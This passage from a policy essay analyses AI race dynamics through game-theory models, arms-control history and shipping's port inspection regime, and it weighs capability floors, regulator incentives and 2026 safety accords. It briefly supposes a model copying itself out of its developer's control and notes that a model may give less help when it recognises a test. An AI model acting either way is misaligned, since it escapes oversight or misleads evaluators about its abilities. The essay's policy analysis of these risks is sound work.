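AI executives have described their situation in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Executives can say such things without committing to anything, but if these two were sincere, their companies are not in the low-hazard range.

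### Hidden models

Developers often use a model internally before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that stops pacing and races in secret builds a lead before the rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards. Pacing still fails at any lag in the low range and survives any lag in the high range. In the middle range it survives only up to a certain lag, much like restraint between A, B and C.

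The table shows the results of their formula for the example above, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3. The lags are in quarters, assuming that this rate corresponds to δ = 0.9 a quarter, so one unit of time in the model is about seven years.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in seven years of racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | None |
| 0.6 | 45% | 2.5 quarters |
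| 0.75 | 53% | 7.6 quarters |
| 0.9 | 59% | 17 quarters |
| 1 or more | 63% or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of starting profit. Racing in secret is worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately and almost 0.42 if it takes very long to notice, so with a long enough lag, secret racing is worth more than pacing. These values are only illustrative, and faster growth in profits from AI would raise both cutoffs. Still, in this example two well-informed firms would race with a 39% chance of ruin within seven years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, could shorten the lag.

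### When faster news makes things worse

But shortening the lag doesn't always help. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, a firm that stops can never restart, and it learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Each firm also suspects the other may be a "crazy" type that will never stop. Two sensible firms almost always stop when trust is high, but both race until disaster when it is very low.

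Faster news can do harm at intermediate levels of trust. In one example, each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes longer than about two quarters on average, two sensible firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long in such a dangerous race. If news arrives faster than that, each firm does better by waiting, so neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow makes sense only once the average delay falls to about half a quarter.

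The example assumes an extremely dangerous race, and the reversal occurs only within a limited range of trust. Still, it suggests that better monitoring may not always reduce the danger, particularly when rivals barely trust each other.

### Knowing who is ahead

A decision record contains test results, so it can reveal how capable a rival's models are as well as how strict its rules are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first version of the AI race model mentioned above, found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk.

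In their model, nature gives each team a capability between 0 and μ, and the team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

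| Situation | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Milder rivals, capability matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When both capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Its safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a lead of 0.2 over a bitter rival takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when that capability is low, and a team with low capability rarely wins if capability matters a lot. Complete ignorance of capabilities is safest in both rows, but nobody could arrange it because developers test their own models.

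Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, showed that much depends on one assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. They let luck play a part by making the chance of winning

e^(mk_i) / (e^(mk_i) + e^(mk_j))

where k is a team's score and m is how decisive a small lead is. In the case they plot, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. At that level, a team that cuts its safety by 0.1 against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. When luck matters more, public information is safer, because a team that discovers it is far behind has little reason to take risks and its rival can afford to be careful.

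The historical cases suggest that both knowledge of a rival's progress and ignorance of it can drive a race. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then hurried and launched its own satellite within four months. In the missile race, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961 they had learned that it had only 4, while the United States had 40. The correction doesn't seem to have stopped the build-up, since the United States had produced more than 1,000 by 1965.

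For AI, this is a reason to separate the two kinds of information where possible. Rivals need to know whether a developer applied its threshold and required safeguards. They don't always need the exact score, which may show them how close the race is.

### What a record gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes another drawback of disclosure, the "transparency–security trade-off". Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a state that cheats, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

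Between the world wars, France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the building of large warships, which countries could count through espionage, without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that the superpowers could monitor from outside.

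AI is nearer to the difficult end of this range. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and don't resemble civilian goods. The dated text of a safety threshold reveals almost nothing sensitive. But the records most likely to reveal lenient enforcement, such as full transcripts of a cyber test, are among the riskiest to share, because they could show competitors how a model works and attackers how to use it.

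In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states always reach a deal if monitoring is harmless, however tempting it is to cheat. This is compatible with the result that firms race at low hazard even when they see everything, because the firms have different incentives from the states. Arming is a pure expense in the model, so a deal always leaves a surplus for both sides to share, whereas AI development is profitable, and two firms that both gain from a race have no such surplus to divide.

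### Disagreement over the evidence

Rivals with access to the same facts may still disagree about what those facts prove. Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. They had little direct evidence, but the lack of it didn't surprise them because Iraq had been good at hiding such programmes. An inspection that found nothing could therefore hardly change their minds.

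AI evaluators at METR have already had a milder disagreement over Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If a rival had promised to loosen its own rules if Anthropic crossed that threshold without adequate safeguards, each side could have read the same risk report and accused the other of bad faith.

A race is also harder to stop when no one is sure where the danger begins. Isaak Mengesha's *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments on climate change in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

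### Nobody in charge of the response

Even if B and C agree that A has loosened its threshold and that this is dangerous, they have no power over A. As Mengesha notes, no single actor has authority across all the domains involved. California can fine a developer, but not another state for weakening its own law or a foreign government for ignoring a waiver. B and C can loosen their own rules in return, but that harms them as well.

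Governments that could respond to a breach sometimes choose not to. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront countries that break arms agreements because it wants to protect the negotiating process. NIPP is sceptical of arms control, but the incentive it describes is plausible. If country A knows that country B values the agreement more than it minds a small breach, A can commit many small breaches.

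### The case for transparency without enforcement

Mengesha gives the strongest reply, arguing that transparency may substantially improve coordination even without enforcement. Developers' frameworks concentrate on preventing harm, and none tells outsiders much about what the company would do if prevention failed. If a cyberattack disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model copied itself out of its developer's control but failed to improve itself further, the organisations involved would have to learn during the emergency how the others reason.

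Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of possible emergencies chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario. Each plan would state what triggers a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside. The plans would be dated and follow a standard format, so registry staff could compare them and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to act. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential, which would ease the problem of secrecy.

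Mengesha accepts that no mechanism can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but thinks it is better to start with an imperfect one now than to wait for a perfect one, because institutions learn by practising. Many countries still cannot do all they have formally promised under the International Health Regulations, which require them to report dangerous outbreaks. Mengesha sees this as a reason to start early. A basic registry would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises, and one or two countries could start it.

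Whether this would work against a race depends on the game the domains are playing. Suppose, unlike in the original example, that a domain that loosens alone attracts no business because customers distrust it. It would get 18, which is 30 of activity less 12 of harm, so no domain would want to go first. Once two have loosened, the original payoffs apply. Each domain now wants to be strict if the others are and loose if they aren't. If q is the chance that both others stay strict, and they otherwise both loosen, a domain should stay strict when

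30q − 24(1 − q) ≥ 18q − 6(1 − q), or q ≥ 0.6.

If A, B and C each put that chance at 50%, all three will loosen, although none wants to. Believable plans that raised it to 70% would keep all three strict without a penalty. In the original example, no level of confidence is enough to keep them strict, because an institution gains 18 by loosening even when q is 1.

The registry could also help in the repeated game if the domains are patient enough and detection is fast enough to sustain restraint. Racing is still possible then, but plans filed in advance could help the domains settle on restraint. If they agreed beforehand on what counted as loosening, B would also be less likely to mistake a harmless change for an attack. The registry could help in the same way in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But at a low hazard, or in a game that the domains play only once, even honest plans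 can change nothing. A could announce that it will loosen, B and C could believe it, and all three would still loosen.

Mengesha's argument is most convincing for the emergencies the registry mainly covers. Nearly everyone would want to contain an escaped model, even if each organisation hoped the others would pay for it. But a domain with a strict threshold loses business every day, whether or not an emergency ever comes, so the temptation to abandon the threshold is much stronger.

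Mengesha also expects some participants to file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and others to mistake filing a plan for being prepared. The full proposal therefore adds rewards and penalties. Organisations with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act when their own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. These additions would make the registry more useful against a race because they would change what a domain gains by lowering its safety thresholds.

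## What must be added to records for institutions to coordinate?

Records help institutions coordinate only if somebody can use them to make loosening unprofitable. Four questions help to judge whether a measure does this:

- Does it make thresholds comparable between domains?
- Does it change the gain from loosening, which is 18 in the three-domain example?
- Does it bind every important domain?
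- Does it settle who acts on a breach?

Shipping has a system that comes close to meeting all four tests, and it deals with much the same problem.

### How ports discipline flags

Every merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and that country must enforce international safety rules on board. Owners can register almost anywhere, and some countries, known as flags of convenience, compete for foreign owners with low fees and taxes. A country can also attract owners by enforcing the safety rules less strictly. If one of its ships spills oil, much of the harm falls on other countries' coasts. Countries that register ships are therefore in a similar position to A, B and C.

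Coastal states have a remedy because ships have to enter a port to unload. In 1982, European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). Members inspect foreign ships against the same international conventions, pool the results in one database and detain unsafe ships until the owners fix them. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans in 2025.

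The pooled records rank the flags. As Paris MoU (2026) explains, every flag with at least 30 inspections in three years goes on a white, grey or black list. The lists take detentions in 7% of inspections as the benchmark. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)).

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit is black, one with fewer than the lower limit is white, and the rest are grey. The square root allows for chance, as in the test for A's and B's incidents. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors inspected ships under Cameroon's flag 138 times and detained 44, against an upper limit of 15. They inspected Danish ships 1,163 times and detained 15, against a lower limit of 67. The number of inspections measures exposure, and AI incident records mostly have no such measure.

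The latest lists have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. About 16% of inspections of ships under black-listed flags ended in detention. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the best-known flags of convenience, are all on the white list, with detention rates between 3% and 6%. Countries can evidently compete for foreign shipowners without being especially lax about safety, at least where ports check the ships.

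A flag's rank also affects how often inspectors board its ships. The European Union's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024) gives each ship a risk profile based on the flag's record and the ship's type, age, operator and past detentions. Sound ships under a poor flag lose time to extra inspections, so their owners have a reason to switch flags. Ports could also compete for traffic by inspecting less, so each country commits to a fair share of the region's inspections. Authorities must also clear new results for publication within 72 hours, whereas detecting A's loosening from incident counts would take about four and a half years.

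The heaviest penalty is a ban from port. In September 2024, inspectors at the Italian port of Chioggia detained the Olga S, a ship registered in St Kitts and Nevis. It was the ship's third detention, and Inspenet reports that it triggered a three-month ban from every port in the region. Paris MoU's *Banning* says a ship is banned after three detentions within 36 months if its flag is black-listed, or within 24 months if its flag is grey-listed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/3099* (2024) extends the 24-month rule to white-listed flags and makes bans longer for repeat offenders, with a permanent ban as the maximum. Member states have until 6 July 2027 to put it into national law.

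A country can't exempt the ships that fly its flag from a convention's standards by staying out of the convention. Inspectors must treat those ships no better than the ships of countries that joined, and normally examine them in more detail. Most voluntary agreements are weaker because the least careful party can avoid their requirements by not signing.

Exclusion would also end the race between A, B and C. Suppose each strict domain refuses products approved under a looser threshold than its own. If A loosens alone, it can no longer take customers from B and C. It keeps its own 30 of activity and bears 12 of harm, so it gets 18, compared with 48 without exclusion and 30 if it had stayed strict. If B has already loosened, A gets 18 by staying strict and 6 by loosening. Loosening therefore leaves A 12 worse off whatever the others do. The threat is also believable, because a domain protects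 its own activity by refusing risky products, whereas it would harm itself by loosening in retaliation.

The shipping system still has gaps. The Paris MoU warns of ships that fly false flags and of substandard ships that pass through members' waters without calling at a port. The share of inspections ending in detention has risen for two years and is well above its pre-pandemic level. Detention rates are also hard to compare between regions. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a rate of 9.07% for the Black Sea, against 4.18% under the Paris agreement. The Black Sea may have worse ships or stricter inspectors, or the two groups may calculate the rate differently.

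### What would be a port for AI?

The equivalent of a port for AI would be a point that a model must pass through and that someone other than its developer can close. The most obvious candidate is a large market. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU, and few frontier developers would want to lose those customers. But customers can reach a foreign service online, and nobody can keep out a model whose weights are already public.

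Controls on market access also come too late for some dangers. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach both happened while OpenAI was testing agents, so an inspection before release would have missed them. It would also miss any model that a developer uses only internally.

Data centres are a better candidate because every frontier model needs one for training and use. Their operators could refuse to run a model until an outside inspector had approved it. But Google runs its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers whose models they host, so these companies have a financial interest in not refusing. A government would have to order them to require approval, and a developer could then look for a data centre in another country.

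Chip suppliers are even fewer, and a government can stop a shipment with export controls. But this works only before delivery, because it is hard to take chips back from a buyer who later drops a safeguard.

Port inspectors could also apply existing common rules on things like fire doors and lifeboats, whereas an AI inspector would first have to decide which threshold to apply.

### A common floor for three risks

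Anterola and colleagues try to provide that threshold. They propose a minimum for all developers and a shared way to measure it, because two developers could adopt the same wording but test for it differently. They get an illustrative result for cyberattacks, no result for biological weapons, and a usable but generous minimum for automated research.

For cyberattacks, the lowest floor is completing the simulated network attack, and both April 2026 models would have crossed it. Testers would have to use the same testing software, number of attempts and budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). The budget matters because models get further with a larger one, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million tokens.

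Anterola and colleagues count a model as crossing the floor only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. They chose this rule so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky run, but with the type of interval they use, a single success puts the lower end above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of crossing the floor in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would solve this problem, but it would change the April verdicts. Mythos Preview, with 6 successes in 10 attempts, would still cross, but GPT-5.5, with 2 in 10, would not, because its interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

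They also estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion in harm a year. To bring that down to $1 billion, a developer's access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. These figures are very rough. They start from an estimate of $500 billion in annual cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The estimates also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. The floor doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

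A bigger problem is that the lowest floor quickly became outdated. OpenAI has since designated Astra as Critical, well above that floor. Anterola and colleagues plan higher floors for models that find software flaws or break into hardened networks on their own, and those floors now matter more.

For biological weapons, the three leading developers already use similar words. Each describes a model that gives meaningful help to people with limited expertise or resources. But no test supports a common number. An attacker would have to succeed at a series of stages, so the overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each:

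P = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_k

If AI raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to 100%, P doubles. But if a later, practical stage has only a 1% chance of success, P still can't exceed 1%. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already do very well, rather than the practical stages that hold attackers back.

Anthropic has come closest to measuring the whole process, in trials that compare people working with and without a model. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under a warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. These differences may mean nothing, because the trials were small and had no confidence intervals, and a model may give less help when it recognises a test. Cyber researchers can check their estimates against real attacks, but there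 have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues are right not to propose a numerical floor, since one based on this evidence would look more precise than it is.

The floor for automated research measures how fast AI improves. A developer crosses it when its models improve at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. This combines two existing thresholds. OpenAI's refers to five times the 2024 pace for several months, and Anthropic's to double the normal pace for a year. Measured in months of normal progress, the extra progress is the same:

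- OpenAI, taking "several months" as three: (5 − 1) × 3 = 12
- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 = 12

Anterola and colleagues calculate the pace with a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, compared with a trend of about 16. The pace was therefore 2.7 times normal, and the model did not cross the threshold.

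But the two thresholds are equivalent only for those exact durations. A developer that kept up four times the normal pace for a year would make four years' progress and never cross the floor, although it would far exceed Anthropic's doubling threshold. The calculation also relies on release dates, so a developer could stay below the floor by delaying a release. A better floor would count the extra progress accumulated over any period and use the dates when models finished training.

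Even a perfect floor would pass only the comparability test. Anterola and colleagues call their floor "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for falling below a shared floor. Without a penalty, A would still gain 18 by going below the floor.

### Making loosening cost more than 18

The simplest addition is a charge for loosening. If each domain has to pay more than 18 whenever it loosens, A, B and C all do better to stay strict. Liability for harm to others would be enough in the original example, because a domain that pays for all the harm it causes loses 6 by loosening.

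However, liability doesn't work in every race. In the version without spillovers, a domain gained 6 by loosening even though it bore all the harm itself. It would owe nothing because it had harmed nobody else. Only a charge for loosening, rather than for the harm, would stop it.

The charge also has to be larger when detection is unreliable. If an auditor catches half of all loosenings, A will expect to pay only half the charge, so the charge must exceed 36. If the auditor also wrongly accuses a strict domain 5% of the time, it must exceed 40, because

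(0.50 − 0.05) × charge > 18.

Better records therefore allow a smaller and fairer penalty. A system that detected 90% of loosenings and falsely flagged only 1% of strict domains would need a penalty of just over 20.

Existing fines for AI developers are probably too small. Those in the state laws are trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The EU's are much larger, but a developer that faced a fine of €1.5 billion and expected to earn an extra €2 billion by skipping a safeguard would still expect to gain €500 million. Losing access to the market would cost it far more, which is another reason to look for the equivalent of a port, where access can be refused.

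Compensation has a limit too, since a court can't collect more than a company owns. A small developer that could cause $100 billion in damage will ignore most of that sum, because it would go bankrupt long before paying it. Lawmakers could require insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect developers. But insurers have little data for pricing a disaster that has never happened.

Charging states is harder because courts usually cannot make one country pay another for weakening its law. Governments could deposit money with a neutral body and forfeit it after a proven breach, like the bonds in Mengesha's proposal for a response registry. They would still have to agree on who decides whether a breach occurred.

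### Paying the people who check

Any penalty depends on careful inspection, so how inspectors are paid matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a market in which AI companies must use a private regulator licensed by the government, an idea similar to Ball's. Each regulator decides whether to spend money on good tests. A careful regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a careless one catches none but saves the cost of testing, which is set at 1. Companies see which kind they face before they decide how safe to be.

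The government can't tell the two kinds of regulator apart. A flat fee therefore achieves nothing, because both earn it and the careless one keeps the savings. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A bounty rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 for each company, the regulators earn the following:

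| How companies behave | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under a bounty, a careful regulator frightens companies into behaving and then has nobody left to catch. It loses its investment, so regulators become careless and companies become unsafe again. The vigilant payment rewards the regulator for the deterrence, so being careful pays 0.2 and being careless pays nothing. The payment has to exceed

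1 / (1 − p²),

where 1 is the extra cost of being careful and p is the share of unsafe companies that a careless regulator would catch anyway. When p is 0, any payment above 1 is enough.

Even with vigilant payments, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one if companies are always safe, so standards can slip until unsafe companies return. Larger payments reduce this problem, but they also lead regulators to slow down projects whose benefits outweigh their risks. Bova and colleagues would accept more of these delays when an accident would badly harm outsiders, as it might with frontier AI.

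A more serious difficulty is that the government has to find out what the regulator missed. Suppose it discovers only a fraction m of the misses. A careless regulator then keeps its payment the rest of the time, so the payment must exceed 1/m to make being careful worthwhile. If the government discovers a quarter of the misses, the payment must be above 4, compared with 1 if it discovers them all. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies itself. Incident records could help. The government could hold back part of each payment for several years and cancel it if an incident revealed a danger that the regulator should have found.

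The model also matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out assessor shopping. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much this omission matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of the auditors' readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Illinois has adopted only part of this approach, since developers there will still choose their own AI auditors.

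In a later paper, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Bova, Han and others add users to the model. They find that users who trust AI only when its regulator is effective can also keep regulators careful, as long as regulating well doesn't cost too much. Users would need published records of each regulator's performance, like those that ports keep on flag states.

### What the 2026 proposals would change

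On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process.

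Later proposals address the pace of development more directly. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

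Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the U.S. and Chinese governments have set up regular talks and a channel for AI incidents.

| Proposal | Comparable thresholds? | Changes the gain from loosening? | Whom it binds | Who acts on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not yet | Only through reputation | Six American companies, by promise | Each company's own board |
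| Amodei's law | Possibly, through outside tests | Yes, if the government can block training | Developers covered by the law | The government |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Yes, if the measure works | Not without a penalty | Developers that agree | The developers themselves |
| US–China channel | No | No | Two governments | Either government, if it chooses |

The accord is the weakest of the plans for developers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and the auditor's report goes to the company's own board, where rivals can't see it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies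 that signed already had several of the practices in place. Gan points out that the accord also leaves them free to go as fast as they like.

Still, the accord could lead to something better. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open that lawmakers may later make the steps compulsory. Nvidia, which supplies chips to other developers, also signed. It could enforce the rules much as a port does with ships, by refusing to sell to developers that break them, but the accord doesn't include this.

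The US government's separate framework for testing models before release could provide the missing common test. But Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that participation is voluntary and that only selected companies will know the details. A rival deciding whether to stay strict therefore can't compare developers, though officials may be able to.

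Amodei's plan does best because it gives somebody the power to stop a developer. Its waiting period would also apply to every covered developer at once, so none would fall behind another by waiting. In Gan's model, a delay that everyone shares reduces each developer's expected payoff by only about 0.25% a month, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would lower it by less than 1%. The plan's weaknesses are that some developers are outside the law's reach and that someone would have to measure how much stronger one model is than another to apply the phrase "much stronger".

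OpenAI suggests measuring its own limits by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is easy to calculate, and developers already calculate it.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Such training can make an agent much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Kaplan's objection is strong, and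 Revesz saw the same problem in pollution rules, where limiting one thing moves competition to another. Several measures together, including tests of what agents can do, would be harder to get around.

The channel between Washington and Beijing could help either government find out whether an alarming event was an accident before reacting. This matters because false alarms are harmful when domains respond to a suspected loosening of safety thresholds by loosening their own. But the channel doesn't reduce what either country gains by moving faster.

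### When competitors may not agree

Competition law limits what rival developers can promise one another. An agreement to delay new models looks much like an agreement between manufacturers to restrict output, which American and European law generally forbid. Developers can't rely on good intentions as a defence. American engineers banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that it would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this race-to-the-bottom argument in 1978, ruling that the engineers could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

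Informal government support doesn't remove the risk either. In 1940 the court held that oil companies that had fixed prices were not immune just because officials knew and tacitly approved. The signatories of the White House accord therefore have to be careful about what they discuss at their meetings, even though the president also signed it.

Competition law sometimes protects safety by stopping companies from agreeing to limit it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. AI developers that meet to set a common minimum standard could similarly agree not to exceed it.

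Developers can coordinate in ways that carry less legal risk. They can agree on how to run a test more easily than on how long to wait after it, because a shared test leaves each free to decide its own pace. They can also jointly ask lawmakers for a binding rule, and American law generally protects such requests. This favours Amodei's legislative route over a private agreement like the one Altman and Brockman describe. Congress could also write a narrow exemption for safety agreements, with a regulator present at the meetings, because without one the companies best placed to stop a race have a legal reason not to try.

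### Who benefits from common rules

Common rules can protect large companies from smaller ones. An annual audit costing $5 million would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 2.5% at one that earns $200 million. David Sacks has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). It is fair to be suspicious when market leaders ask for regulation, though they may also be right about the danger.

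Secrecy makes the problem worse. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints from smaller labs about the government's testing framework. They can't prepare for rules they can't read, while their larger competitors discussed the draft. Publishing the rules would remove this advantage. Test questions should stay private if they would help attackers or let developers train their models to pass.

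Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as the American states largely do below $500 million in revenue. But a small developer could still release a dangerous model. A public fund for testing would work better than an exemption, because it would cover small developers' testing costs while still requiring them to test their models.

The other serious objection is that a common rule may lock in a bad standard. Anterola and colleagues reject Cybench, a well-known set of hacking exercises, because leading models already solve about 93% of them. A floor based on it would no longer distinguish between those models. A biological floor based on today's tests might also lead every developer to study planning and neglect the practical stages that matter more. If three domains use three different tests, one test may detect a problem that the others miss.

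The EU's amended directive on shipping offers one way to keep a standard current. It lets the Commission add new safety conventions without rewriting the whole law, once they are in force and the Paris MoU's members have adopted them. AI tests go out of date much faster than ship safety rules, so a common floor would need a review at least every year. The floor should also leave each domain free to run extra tests and set stricter limits, to protect its own people and to check whether the common test still works.
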